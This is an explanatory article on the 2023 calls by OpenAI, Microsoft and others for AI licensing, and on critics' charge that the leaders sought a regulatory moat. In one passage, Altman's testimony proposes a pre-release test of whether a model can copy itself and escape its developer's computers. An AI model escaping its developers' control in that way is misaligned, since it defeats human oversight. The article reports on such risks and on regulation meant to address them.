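# The 2023 calls by leading AI developers for licensing, and the charge that they sought to block competitors

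## The AI market and the meaning of licensing in spring 2023

On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, asked the US Senate for a federal agency that would license the most capable AI models. Some other developers made similar proposals. Open-source programmers, investors and a number of prominent researchers replied that the industry's leaders wanted a law that would keep rivals out. Much of this dispute about motive depended on how hard it was that spring to build a model that could compete with OpenAI's, and on what a license would require a company to do.

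### Who could train the strongest models

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It runs on a large language model, a program that learns to predict the next word from enormous amounts of text and can then answer questions, write essays and produce computer code. By January 2023 ChatGPT reportedly had more than 100 million monthly users, according to *Old Moats for New Models*, an economic study of competition in the industry by Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj. In March OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4. Google had a chatbot called Bard, and Anthropic, a startup founded by former OpenAI researchers, had one called Claude. Meta, the owner of Facebook, had trained a family of models called LLaMA. Companies like these, which train models at or near the highest level of capability of their time, are called frontier developers.

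OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sold or offered access to their models without giving customers a copy. A customer sent text to the company's servers and got text back. OpenAI had also become secretive about its methods. The news site The Decoder reported that the company withheld the size of its recent models, the details of their training and the data it had used for competitive reasons.

Money was the more obvious obstacle. *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* (Meyer, 2024) gives an outside estimate of $4.6 million for training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Altman said at an MIT event in April 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, according to TechSpot's *Size doesn't matter for AI models, says OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*.

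Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, later estimated the cost of GPT-4 at only $40 million. The two figures probably do not conflict, because the $40 million covers only the electricity for the final training run and the value the hardware lost during that run. Cottier and colleagues assume that a chip loses a little over a quarter of its value in a year, so a three-month run accounts for about 8 percent of the chip's price. Experiments and failed attempts multiply the computing bill by somewhere between 1.2 and 4, and researchers' salaries and shares add to the total. They estimate that buying the hardware outright cost about $800 million.

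The $800 million was a concern for a newcomer with no chips of its own. It could rent them, but Cottier and colleagues found that public cloud prices made training about twice as expensive on average, and the biggest sellers of cloud computing, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, were not neutral parties. VentureBeat reported in April 2023 that Nvidia held about 88 percent of the market for graphics processors, and that ChatGPT had reportedly required more than 10,000 of them to train. The cost of training the largest models had also grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016.

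OpenAI relied on Microsoft for computing power. In January 2023 OpenAI (2023) announced a multibillion-dollar investment from Microsoft, which had also invested in 2019 and 2021. OpenAI trained all its models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and Azure was to remain its exclusive cloud provider. The title of Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s $13 Billion OpenAI Tie-Up Cleared by UK Watchdog* (2025) gives the size of the investment. Britain's competition authority, the CMA, spent more than a year examining whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI, and decided in 2025 that it had material influence but not control. One reason, quoted in Silicon UK's *CMA Drops Microsoft’s OpenAI Probe Amid Government Growth Focus*, was that OpenAI had recently come to rely less on Microsoft for computing power, which was not yet the case in 2023. Economists call a firm already established in a market an incumbent and a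 firm trying to get in an entrant. OpenAI was an unusual incumbent because it was a young company with a famous product that depended on the hardware of one of the largest corporations in the world.

Anthropic's fundraising plans suggest how much money a developer needed to keep up. That spring the company was seeking as much as $5 billion over two years, according to a TechCrunch report summarized in Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI*. It told investors that it would need to spend a billion dollars within 18 months on a model ten times more capable than the best then available. It also predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. That prediction deserves some skepticism because it was part of a pitch to investors.

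### The LLaMA leak and the Google memo

A trained model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are adjusted during training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own computer, alter it and pass it on. An open-weight model, which most people in 2023 called "open source", is one whose weights anyone can download. Meta did not intend LLaMA to be open-weight. It announced the model on February 24 and, as CyberScoop reported, gave the weights only to researchers whom it approved case by case. A week later, in early March, somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread across the internet.

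Programmers then began to fine-tune LLaMA, which means training the finished model further on a small set of examples. A technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA) made this very cheap. Ordinary fine-tuning may change every number in the model's large tables of weights. LoRA leaves those tables unchanged and trains a correction to each, which is the product of two thin tables. A full correction to a 4,000-by-4,000 table would have 16 million entries, while the two thin tables, 4,000 by 2 and 2 by 4,000, have 16,000 in total.

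Luke Sernau, a senior software engineer at Google, warned in an internal memo that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat". He posted it in early April, and colleagues shared it thousands of times, according to Love, Metz and Alba (2023), in *‘We have no secret sauce’*. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis published the text on May 4 without naming its writer (Patel and Ahmad, 2023, *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*). "Moat" is the investor Warren Buffett's term for a lasting advantage that protects a business from competitors, such as low costs from size, patents, a strong brand or a high price of entry (Daniel, 2023, *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett’s decades-old economic moat theory*).

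Sernau thought Google had none of these in AI. Its models were still slightly better than the open ones, he wrote, but the gap was closing fast. Fine-tuning took a day and about $100, so thousands of people could try ideas and build on each other's improvements. He expected these small, rapid improvements to overtake a giant model that took months to retrain. Secrecy would not help, since researchers kept leaving for other companies and taking their knowledge with them. Customers would not pay for a restricted model if a free one was about as good. In his view, all of this applied to OpenAI too, and it was making the same mistakes.

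His evidence was a diary of the weeks after the leak:

- March 13: Stanford researchers released Alpaca, a LLaMA model fine-tuned to follow instructions, and another programmer showed how to do the same job within hours on a single consumer graphics card.
- March 18: a programmer got LLaMA running at a practical speed on a MacBook.
- March 19: a team from several universities released Vicuna, which cost $300 to train and, by its makers' test, roughly matched Bard.
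- April 3: Berkeley researchers released Koala, for $100. In more than half of the comparisons, people preferred it to ChatGPT or had no preference.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Vicuna's makers had used GPT-4 as the judge, a method that Sernau himself called suspect. Nearly all the projects also started from LLaMA, which a very large company had paid to train, though Sernau did list one set of models that the chip company Cerebras had trained from scratch. Later in May, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested the central claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, including two sizes of LLaMA, on ChatGPT's answers, as several of the cheap projects had done. In blind comparisons, crowd workers rated about 70 percent of the copies' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. Yet on standard tests of knowledge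 and coding, the copies closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT. They had picked up its confident style without its accuracy, and the raters had missed the errors. Starting from a larger model helped, but adding more imitation data did not. Imitation worked well only for a narrow task, such as answering one type of factual question.

By May 2023 a hobbyist could adapt a good model for the price of a dinner, but someone still had to pay to build that model. Azoulay and colleagues, writing about a year later, expected the incumbents to win even if their methods leaked, because rivals would still lack the computing power, private data and user feedback. They point out that Google's search engine became dominant even though its competitors understood the technology. They thought the best hope for open models was a large company, such as Meta, that would support them for its own reasons,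 unlike the other incumbents.

TechCentral reported that a Google spokesman confirmed an employee had written the memo but said it was not an official strategy document. Patel and Ahmad stressed that it was one person's opinion and that they disagreed with it. Still, on the day the memo appeared, the programmer Willison (2023), in *Leaked Google document*, called it the most interesting writing on language models he had seen in a while.

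Altman testified twelve days later. Anyone who had followed the news now had a ready explanation for his request, which was that the leaders had just learned they had no moat and one of them was asking Congress to build it. Techdirt's *Sam Altman Wants The Government To Build Him A Moat* read the hearing this way. But the memo is weak evidence about OpenAI, because Sernau worked for a competitor, wrote in early April, and knew OpenAI's position only from outside. He wanted Google to publish the weights of some small models and profit from what outsiders built on them, as it had done with its Android phone software. He did not suggest that Google turn to the government.

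### What a license is, and what it is not

Licensing forbids an activity without prior permission from an agency, which can refuse or revoke it. No American utility, for example, may run a nuclear reactor without a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. For AI, the licensed activity would be training or releasing certain models. Registration requires much less, since a person only has to notify an authority and can then proceed. Lobbyists in Washington must register with Congress, for instance, but Congress does not choose who may lobby.

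Ex ante regulation is the wider term for rules that apply before any harm has occurred. It includes licenses and compulsory tests. A drug company, for example, must run trials and satisfy the Food and Drug Administration that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it. Liability applies after harm has occurred. Nobody needs a permit to sell a ladder, but a customer who breaks a leg when a rung snaps can sue the manufacturer, which gives the manufacturer a reason to test its rungs. A small company will usually prefer liability because it can start selling at once and pays only if something goes wrong. But a court cannot collect more than the company owns, which matters if the harm is a catastrophe.

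Rules that apply in advance can create a regulatory moat, a lasting advantage that comes from the law. If compliance cost $5 million a year, it would take 0.05% of revenue from a company with $10 billion in revenue and all of it from a startup with $5 million. The advantage can also come from expertise. Azoulay and colleagues list expertise in AI safety and governance among the assets that early leaders build up. If an agency required such expertise for a license, the leaders would already have it.

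Regulatory capture differs from a moat, although many critics in 2023 used the phrase to mean one. A regulator is captured when it advances the interests of the industry it oversees instead of the public's, as *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) defines the term. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the process need not be corrupt. Officials who know less about a technology than the companies do may come to adopt the companies' view of it. An honest agency can create a moat by enforcing a rule that only rich firms can afford to follow, while a captured agency might be lenient with every firm, including newcomers. The United States had no AI agency to capture in May 2023, but the critics' usage still has some support because *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) also counts the domination of legislatures as capture.

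Economists have long suspected that companies ask for rules out of self-interest. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for" their benefit. Bruce Yandle added in 1983 that sincere and self-interested people can want the same rule. His example was the ban on Sunday liquor sales, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers welcomed because it closed their legal competitors for a day. In this example the two motives belong to separate groups, but one company can easily have both.

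## What OpenAI asked Congress for

OpenAI made its proposals in Altman's written testimony, his answers at a hearing that lasted nearly three hours, and three documents the company wrote over the next five weeks. It did not give Congress a draft bill. These sources share the idea that developers of models above some level of capability should answer to a public authority. They differ on whether a developer would need permission or only have to give notice, which models the rule would cover, and who would administer it.

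### The written request and the spoken one

*Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023) is mostly about OpenAI's products and safety practices, with the request to Congress near the end. Altman wanted developers of the most powerful models to test them before release, both internally and with outside testers, and to publish the results. To ensure this, he wrote, the government should consider "a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities", along with incentives to comply.

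The "or" matters because registration, unlike licensing, requires no permission. Altman did not explain whether he meant a license for the strongest models and registration for those just below them, or whether Congress should pick one. He did not mention a new agency. He also asked for a process in which experts and organizations of many kinds would write the safety standards and revise them as the technology changed, and he suggested that governments look into licensing on a global scale.

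At the hearing, before a subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, he gave a shorter version of the request. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he said that the government "might consider a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above a threshold of capabilities. He left out registration, which the written request had included. That made the spoken request firmer, although "might consider" is still very tentative.

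### How the agency came in

Several senators thought Congress had left social media unregulated for too long and did not want to repeat the mistake. Richard Durbin, the Democrat who chaired the full committee, could not recall large companies ever coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". He asked Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University and a well-known critic of current AI, which existing agency could deal with the dangers of AI. Marcus answered that the country probably needed a new cabinet-level organization. Altman said he supported Marcus's view and that the United States should also lead an international effort. He cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, as a precedent.

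Lindsey Graham, a Republican from South Carolina, then pressed for AI licensing. He pointed out that nobody can build a nuclear plant without a license and asked Altman whether AI tools should need one too. "Yes. We've been calling for this," Altman replied. Graham asked whether the best way to do this was through an agency "more nimble and smarter than Congress", and Altman said that OpenAI would be enthusiastic about one. When Graham asked whether the agency should be able to take a license away and put a company out of business, Altman said, "Clearly, that should be part of what an agency can do."

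Graham's questions were leading. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, told him she did not think a new agency was necessary. He interrupted her several times and said he could not understand how she could hold that view about "the most transformative technology maybe ever". Under the same questioning, she conceded that some AI tools might need a license.

This sequence matters for judging Altman's motives. He asked for licensing in his prepared testimony, without prompting from a senator. Marcus first raised the idea of a new American agency in an answer, Graham then raised it in his questions, and Altman agreed when they suggested it.

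He had made it his own by the time John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, had his turn. Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI, that they might regulate it badly anyway, and that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use it to kill everyone. He wanted to know, in plain English, which two or three rules each of them would make as "queen or king for a day". Altman gave the most complete list of the morning:

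- A new agency would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". It could withdraw the license, and it would make sure that developers complied with safety standards.
- The standards would center on tests for dangerous capabilities, which a model would have to pass before release. One such test would check whether a model can copy itself and escape from its developer's computers.
- Independent experts, who worked for neither the company nor the agency, would audit whether a model met the standards.

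Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer such rules. "I love my current job," Altman said, and he offered to recommend people who were qualified. In the same friendly exchange, he mentioned that he held no equity in OpenAI. No senator pointed out that an agency that recruited from a list supplied by one of the main companies it oversaw would have a problem with regulatory capture from its first day.

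### Which models would need a license

Senator Mazie Hirono, a Democrat from Hawaii, said she could not imagine a licensing scheme for such a vast technology. Altman told her that licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today". He was thinking of a time when developers neared artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can, and he said this might take a long time. By his account, GPT-4 would not have needed a license, and neither would anything programmers had built from the leaked LLaMA weights.

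Jon Ossoff, a Democrat from Georgia, asked Altman to define what a law would cover. Altman first said that it should not stop smaller companies, open-source projects or researchers working at a smaller scale, though some other rules might still apply to them. He saw two ways to decide which systems would "need to be licensed in a very intense way".

The easiest way to decide which models needed a license was to set a threshold of compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A regulator can estimate this in advance from the number of chips and the hours they will run. But compute is only a rough guide to capability. If a better algorithm halves the compute needed to reach the same capability, a model that would have been above a fixed threshold a year earlier will fall below it. Altman acknowledged that the threshold would have to change for this reason. He preferred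 to require a license for any model that could do certain things, which he thought would be more accurate but harder to write into a rule.

Under a capability threshold, the agency would also have to predict what a model could do before it was built, because Altman wanted the license to cover development as well as release. Nobody at the hearing raised this problem. Altman was also inconsistent about when the tests would take place. He told Kennedy that a model should pass them before deployment. Later Josh Hawley, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, asked him about an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and Altman replied that what mattered was standards that a model must pass before training.

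Ossoff pressed him for examples of capabilities that should trigger a license. Altman said he would prefer to answer later in writing, but "in the spirit of just opining" he named two. One was the ability to help create novel biological agents, which fits what he had told Hirono. The other, which does not fit, was the ability to persuade or manipulate people, or to influence their behavior or beliefs. Earlier that morning Altman had called the power of language models "to manipulate, to persuade" one of his greatest concerns, with an election a year away, and Marcus had cited a new study in which opinionated language models changed their users' views. If influencing someone's beliefs were enough, the chatbots of 2023 and many open models would already have needed a license. Altman had warned that he was improvising, so the example is weak evidence of his intentions, but it does show how much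 would have depended on the wording of the threshold.

Marcus proposed a simpler trigger, telling the Senate Judiciary Committee that somebody should review a product before it reached 100 million people. ChatGPT had reportedly passed that number already, so his rule would have applied to OpenAI immediately and to almost no startups. He was less lenient toward open-source work that worried him. His example of a product that an outside agency should check was Auto-GPT, an open-source program that connects a language model to the internet and lets it act with little supervision.

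Cory Booker, a Democrat from New Jersey, feared that a few corporations would control AI. He noted that Microsoft backed OpenAI and that Google backed Anthropic while also building its own models. Altman expected that only "a relatively small number of providers" would be able to make the most advanced models, because of the resources required. He saw danger in that but also a benefit, since the government would have fewer companies to watch closely. He added that there had to be enough providers to give consumers a choice. His remark about oversight was the closest he came at the hearing to saying that a small field might be a good thing, and it supports his critics better than anything else he said there.

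Booker came back to the subject near the end. Altman answered that OpenAI's founders had started the company largely because they shared the concern, and that a great many new businesses were building products on its models. But those businesses are customers that pay OpenAI and depend on it. Altman also praised the startups that were "creating their own" models and said any new rules should preserve them.

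Peter Welch, a Democrat from Vermont, asked what could go wrong with an agency. Altman feared that it might slow American companies until China or someone else moved ahead. He also warned the Senate against a burden that "a company like us could handle but a smaller one couldn't", which would protect OpenAI from smaller competitors. He said that regulation had clearly gone that way before. "The regulatory pressure should be on us," he told Welch, and on Google and the few others in the lead. A moment later, Welch said that nobody should build an AI system without a license, just as nobody builds a nuclear reactor without one. Altman called this "a great analogy" and did not mention that his own proposal would not require a license for most AI systems.

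### The objections in the room

Marcus answered Welch next. He agreed with everything Altman had said and also warned of regulatory capture, in which the government appears to act but "we just keep out the little players" with burdens that only big companies can bear. He compared this to greenwashing, in which a company advertises its concern for the environment but changes little.

Critics of licensing could quote that line, but Marcus himself supported licensing. In *Replies to Senate Queries*, dated June 13, Marcus (2023) asked for a national AI agency and for reviews of large-scale deployments, similar to the Food and Drug Administration's reviews of medicines. Small research deployments would need little more than registration. He also wanted licenses and watermarks for "all deployed generative AI systems", so that people could trace harm to the company responsible. Read literally, that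 covers far more than Altman's license, since it applies to existing systems and has no capability threshold. But its purpose seems to have been more to identify who was responsible for a system than to decide whether the system was safe enough to deploy.

Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, also warned that rules can help "the big guys to get bigger" and shut out new competitors. He worried more about enforcement. Congress could create ten new agencies, he said, but if they lacked money and scientific expertise, the companies would "run circles around them".

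IBM instead proposed what Montgomery called precision regulation, in which the law would govern particular uses of AI and not the technology itself. The same language model would face strict rules if a bank used it to decide who gets a loan and almost none if somebody used it to write jokes. Hirono doubted that this would work for a general-purpose chatbot, since a person can ask it for a joke and then for help with election fraud.

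Montgomery wavered on the agency. When Booker asked whether she could imagine a need for a specialized body to monitor AI, she said "Oh, absolutely", and she more or less agreed that Congress should explore the idea. The next week she argued against such an agency in *Why a single AI regulator just won't work*, published in The Hill. A new regulator would take years to set up, she wrote, and would know nothing about railroads or cars, whereas the agencies that already oversee those industries could hire AI experts. She proposed a federal center that would advise these agencies but have no power to regulate. She also wanted to keep control of AI from being "locked in the hands of a few large companies".

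Montgomery wrote that her reasons had nothing to do with corporate self-interest, but they also suited IBM. In *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery*, dated June 5, Montgomery (2023) said that IBM dealt mainly with other businesses and had little direct contact with consumers, and that the rules should target whoever deploys AI systems that interact with individuals.

Hawley had no faith in an agency either. He said a hundred years of history showed that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate". He asked, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" He wanted Congress to create a federal right of action, letting anyone harmed by generative AI sue the company, alone or in a class action. Altman seemed puzzled and asked whether people couldn't already sue OpenAI, then said that clearer consumer protection laws would definitely be a good thing.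 Marcus did not rule out lawsuits but thought them too slow, since a case can take a decade. Hawley replied that the threat of a suit was what mattered, and asked how IBM would like to face one for $100 billion.

At the hearing, Blumenthal suggested that the duty of care IBM favored fitted Hawley's idea, and Montgomery said, "that's exactly right". But in her June answers, she asked for enforcement by expert agencies "rather than through a private right of action" and saw no need for a new liability framework.

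OpenAI's written reply on liability was less definite. In *Questions for the Record*, dated June 22, Altman (2023) wrote that AI companies, the businesses that build on their models and the users should each be responsible for the choices they control. He feared that too strict a framework would lead developers to censor their models and that too lax a one would let companies profit at society's expense, but he did not say where the balance should lie.

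### The proposals after the hearing

On May 22, Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever set out a more ambitious plan in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They used "superintelligence" to mean AI far more capable than even AGI. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would outperform experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations.

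They expected that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for such systems. It would oversee every project above a certain threshold of capability or resources, such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict how widely a developer deployed a model. Tracking the use of computing power and electricity would make this oversight more practical. Companies could first follow such rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then adopt them. The authority would focus on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, and let each country decide what an AI may say.

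The IAEA is a strange model for a licensing agency because it leaves the licensing of reactors to national bodies such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the example Graham gave. The IAEA itself checks that governments do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The authority OpenAI proposed would have carried out inspections, as the IAEA does, and would also have had some of a national regulator's power over what companies could release.

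In their clearest assurance yet to smaller developers, the founders wrote that companies and open-source projects should be free to develop models below "a significant capability threshold" without this kind of regulation, including "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". They considered the risks of existing systems comparable to those of other internet technologies, and wanted licensing to apply only to systems that nobody had yet built.

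The post also suggested two ways for the leading developers to coordinate. Governments could set up a project that many existing efforts would join, or the developers could agree to limit how much the capability of the best models grew each year. Either plan would have reduced competition among the leaders, and antitrust authorities are usually suspicious of rivals who agree to slow the improvement of their products. But the annual limit would have constrained OpenAI before it constrained developers further behind. The founders presented both plans as safety measures and did not discuss their effect on competition.

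Three weeks later OpenAI answered a request for comments from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department office that advises the president. *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023) is the most precise version of OpenAI's proposal. Developers might have to register training runs that they expected to produce highly capable models, and might need a license to create models "likely to prove more capable than models previously shown to be safe". License holders might have to assess the risks and adopt the best available safeguards and security before deployment. OpenAI pointed out that governments already require licenses in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking.

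This wording deals with the timing problem by openly relying on a forecast, and it sets a threshold that can move. If testers had shown models at the level of GPT-4 to be safe, anyone could build a model up to that level without a license, and only a developer who expected to exceed it would need one. If the new model also proved safe, the threshold would rise to its level. OpenAI did not say who would decide that a model was safe, or whether a decision about a model that stays on a company's servers would also apply to an equally capable open-weight model.

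OpenAI called its own unusual use of computing power "a promising basis" for deciding which companies should have extra duties, and it asked for rules scoped so that everyone could "fairly compete and innovate". It also suggested licensing requirements for the companies that provide the computing power. Presumably, Microsoft, Google and Amazon would then become gatekeepers, because cloud companies would have to turn away large training jobs from unlicensed customers. OpenAI was more cautious about audits than Altman, who had told Kennedy that he would require them. The company wrote that independent assessments "may be increasingly valuable" and that the choice of auditors needed more clarity.

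Altman's written answers to the senators, ten days later, repeat much of this text. They leave out the idea of licensing computing providers, and they list protecting smaller firms from unnecessary regulation as an open question. Kennedy had asked in a follow-up question for a specific list of tests that a model must pass before deployment. Altman sent him a description of how OpenAI itself decided whether to deploy a model, along with the system card for GPT-4, which describes the model's risks and how OpenAI tested for them. An internal safety board reviewed models that were likely to be much more capable than earlier ones. Sometimes OpenAI set a numerical target, such as the share of harmful requests that a model must refuse. At other times it judged whether its understanding of the risks had settled enough to go ahead. An agency could not have used this process to decide whether to grant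 a license, though it may be a sensible way to run a company.

### What OpenAI left open

The versions differ most on who would be in charge.

| Version | What the developer would face | Which models | Who would be in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written testimony for May 16 (Altman) | "Licensing or registration" | Above "a crucial threshold of capabilities" | Not stated |
| Opening statement, May 16 (Senate Judiciary Committee) | Licensing and testing | Above a threshold of capabilities | Not stated |
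| Answer to Kennedy, May 16 (Senate Judiciary Committee) | License, safety tests and independent audits | Above "a certain scale of capabilities" | A new agency |
| Superintelligence post, May 22 (OpenAI) | Inspections, audits, safety tests and limits on deployment | Above a threshold of capability or compute | An international authority |
| Comment to the NTIA, June 12 (OpenAI) | Registration of training runs and a license to create the model | Likely to be more capable than models already shown to be safe | Not stated |
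| Written answers, June 22 (Altman) | Registration, disclosure and licensing | Likely to be more capable than models already shown to be safe | Not stated |

Altman called for a new American agency only when answering senators in person. He may have been telling them what they wanted to hear, or OpenAI may have thought Congress should choose the institution.

OpenAI did not say in any of these versions how high the threshold would be, either in arithmetic operations or in test results. It named no fee and no time limit for a decision. Altman agreed that an agency should be able to revoke a license, but he did not say on what grounds, or whether a developer could appeal. Such details can decide whether a newcomer survives the process, since a startup could run out of money during a review with no deadline.

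OpenAI admitted in its comment to the NTIA that there were "many open questions" about the design of licenses. The gaps in its proposal also have an innocent explanation, since a witness who expects Congress to write a law can leave the details to Congress. Altman said in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) that he had expected one.

OpenAI repeatedly promised to leave projects below the threshold alone, but it never said whether a license holder could publish the weights of a model above it. For open-source developers, this was the most important omission. The conditions OpenAI suggested in June point toward a ban, because a developer who has published a model's weights can no longer secure them, monitor how people use the model, or withdraw it if an agency revokes the license. A more lenient agency might have allowed publication after a risk assessment.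 OpenAI itself shared the weights of its most powerful models only with Microsoft. In his May testimony, Altman said this let the company watch for misuse and helped protect its intellectual property.

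## Where the other AI companies stood

Among the largest developers, only Microsoft joined OpenAI in asking for both a licensing law and a new agency to run it. Google preferred to rely on existing regulators. Anthropic wanted compulsory safety tests but did not call them a license. Most companies that published their models' weights objected to licensing. Microsoft, Google and IBM were all established companies but did not all want licensing, which suggests that a license would not protect a company simply because it was established.

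### Microsoft's licenses for models and data centers

Microsoft published *Governing AI* (2023) on May 25, nine days after Altman testified. In it, the company endorsed his call for licensing and supported a new regulator to carry it out. It proposed different rules for three layers of the technology. Applications would mostly stay under existing law, since a bank that discriminates by race in its mortgages breaks the law whether or not it uses AI. Developers of what Microsoft called highly capable models would need a license, and so would the operators of the data centers that train and run those models.

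Microsoft's proposed model license resembles Altman's but describes more of the procedure. A developer would notify the regulator before a large training run, look for dangerous capabilities, have internal and outside experts test the model, and stop at several checkpoints. The regulator would then license the model for particular uses, and monitoring would continue after release. Microsoft wanted to leave alone the "rich ecosystem of AI models that exists today". It was willing to start with a compute threshold, which it considered imperfect, and replace it with a capability threshold "in short order".

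For the data centers, Microsoft borrowed from banking. Banks must identify their customers so that criminals cannot launder money through them, and Microsoft wanted a similar "know your customer" rule for computing:

- An operator would earn its license by meeting standards for cybersecurity, physical security and safety architecture, and perhaps by complying with export controls.
- The developer of a highly capable model could run it only in a licensed data center.
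- In sensitive cases the operator would check who was using the model. It would also help the regulator confirm that developers held the right licenses, and might have to report any computing job big enough to be a large training run.
- If a model controlled something like a power grid, the operator would need its own way to intervene in case the safety brake in the application failed.

The practical argument for this is that ten thousand chips in one building are easier to find than a file of model weights. Microsoft noted that anyone who has such a file can easily move it across a border.

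Microsoft, which made the proposal, also rents out chips. It had built a supercomputer near Des Moines, Iowa, with more than 10,000 advanced graphics processors, for OpenAI's exclusive use. The company seems to have anticipated the objection. It wrote that developers would have several licensed vendors to choose from and could build their own data center if it met the standards, and that a power company could do the same. That answers the charge of a monopoly, but not the charge that a small cloud company would find the license harder to get than Microsoft would. The license would also have burdened Microsoft, which would have had to police its own customers and answer to a regulator for how well it did so.

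The data-center rule threatened developers of open-weight models more than the model license did. Anyone can run a published model on hardware unknown to regulators. If the law allowed highly capable models to run only in licensed data centers, their developers could hardly publish the weights. OpenAI had left open whether developers could publish them.

In September, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed a legislative framework under which an independent body would license AI developers. Hawley had been more skeptical in May, when he told Altman that agencies usually get captured. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, spoke in support of the framework before the subcommittee. In *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*, Smith (2023) called the risks of the most capable models too important to leave to self-regulation and repeated the request for data-center licenses. He wanted countries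 to accept models that another country had evaluated as safe, just as an airplane can fly from Brussels to New York without a refit over the Atlantic. He also listed the effect on open-source models among the "critical consequences" that Congress still had to consider. Microsoft also had an interest in open source, since it owns GitHub, which stores much of the world's open-source code.

In May, Microsoft wanted existing law to govern most applications, but Smith went further in later remarks. According to Quartz (2023), he called licensing "indispensable" in high-risk scenarios and compared it to a driver's license. He said that no model or application could be released before passing "through that gate".

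Microsoft's support for licensing was not independent of OpenAI's. Microsoft had invested billions in OpenAI and sold access to its models, and the two companies had evidently talked. Microsoft's May plan said that "our colleagues at OpenAI" would soon have contributions of their own on the same topics, and less than three weeks later OpenAI suggested licensing the providers of computing power.

Microsoft also offered to help governments define the threshold, write the requirements for a license and enforce them. A company in that position could set the threshold in its own favor. But few people outside the leading companies knew enough in 2023 to set one.

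### Google's preference for existing regulators

Google had published its plan about a week before Microsoft. *A Policy Agenda for Responsible Progress in Artificial Intelligence* proposes regulating AI systems based on their use rather than their capability. A system is high-risk if its intended use could seriously harm people or property, or cut off access to essential services. Its developer would have to document its purpose and known risks, submit it to a risk assessment and disclose the results, with protection for trade secrets. The assessors would have to be independent but could be "internal or external", so a company's own staff might qualify. The listed requirements do not include a license. A company that broke the rules would get a reasonable chance to fix the problem before paying a penalty.

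Google's disagreement with OpenAI became plain in June, when both companies answered the NTIA's request for comments. Newsio's *Google challenges OpenAI’s calls for government A.I. czar* (2023) quotes Google's filing, in which the company called for a "hub-and-spoke approach" instead of a "Department of AI". The hub would be an agency like the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards and had published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks that January. The hub would supply expertise, and the spokes, the regulators of particular industries, would make decisions such as what a bank may do with a chatbot. Google argued that a single new agency would write rules too rigid for the many settings in which people use AI.

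Google's scheme works well when the danger comes from how a model is used. It works less well against a model that could help anyone build a biological weapon, because a person building one would not apply to any industry's regulator. Altman wanted licensing to address this kind of capability.

Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, said in an interview quoted by Newsio that he was "not opposed" to a new regulator that would license large language models. He thought the government should look at the technology "more holistically", and that NIST was already in a good position to lead. In October 2023, Demis Hassabis, who ran the company's research laboratory, Google DeepMind, suggested that the world start with an international scientific panel like the one on climate change, and perhaps later add a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency to audit AI systems. His proposal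 was fairly close to OpenAI's plan for superintelligence, but with a much slower start.

Google's *Building a responsible regulatory framework for AI* (2020) argued for relying on sectoral experts and existing rules more than two years before ChatGPT, so Google did not invent its preference for existing regulators to oppose OpenAI. But the company still had an interest in the outcome. AI was already used in Search, Maps, Photos and Gmail, as Google's *A shared agenda for responsible AI progress* points out, and a department with authority over AI in general could have regulated most of what the company sold.

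### Anthropic's tests

Anthropic's requests are the hardest to classify. Its *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023), a June response to the NTIA, recommends that developers register large training runs with their national government before training begins. The confidential registry would record what kind of model a company was building, on what computers, when training should finish and what safety plans the company had. Anthropic also wanted the law to require that, before a release, outsiders do red teaming, which means trying to make the model misbehave to find its weaknesses.

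The registry only requires notice, and outside testing need not give anyone a veto. Anthropic added a third element that comes closer to a veto. Researchers would set a risk threshold, and every model would be evaluated against it. A model below the threshold could go ahead under ordinary safety standards. If a model exceeded the threshold and its safeguards were insufficient, the developer would halt deployment and notify the regulators, and somebody, presumably the regulators, would determine the right safeguards "before allowing deployment". Anthropic doesn't ask for a license in the summary of its recommendations, but having to wait for permission to release a model is much like needing a license.

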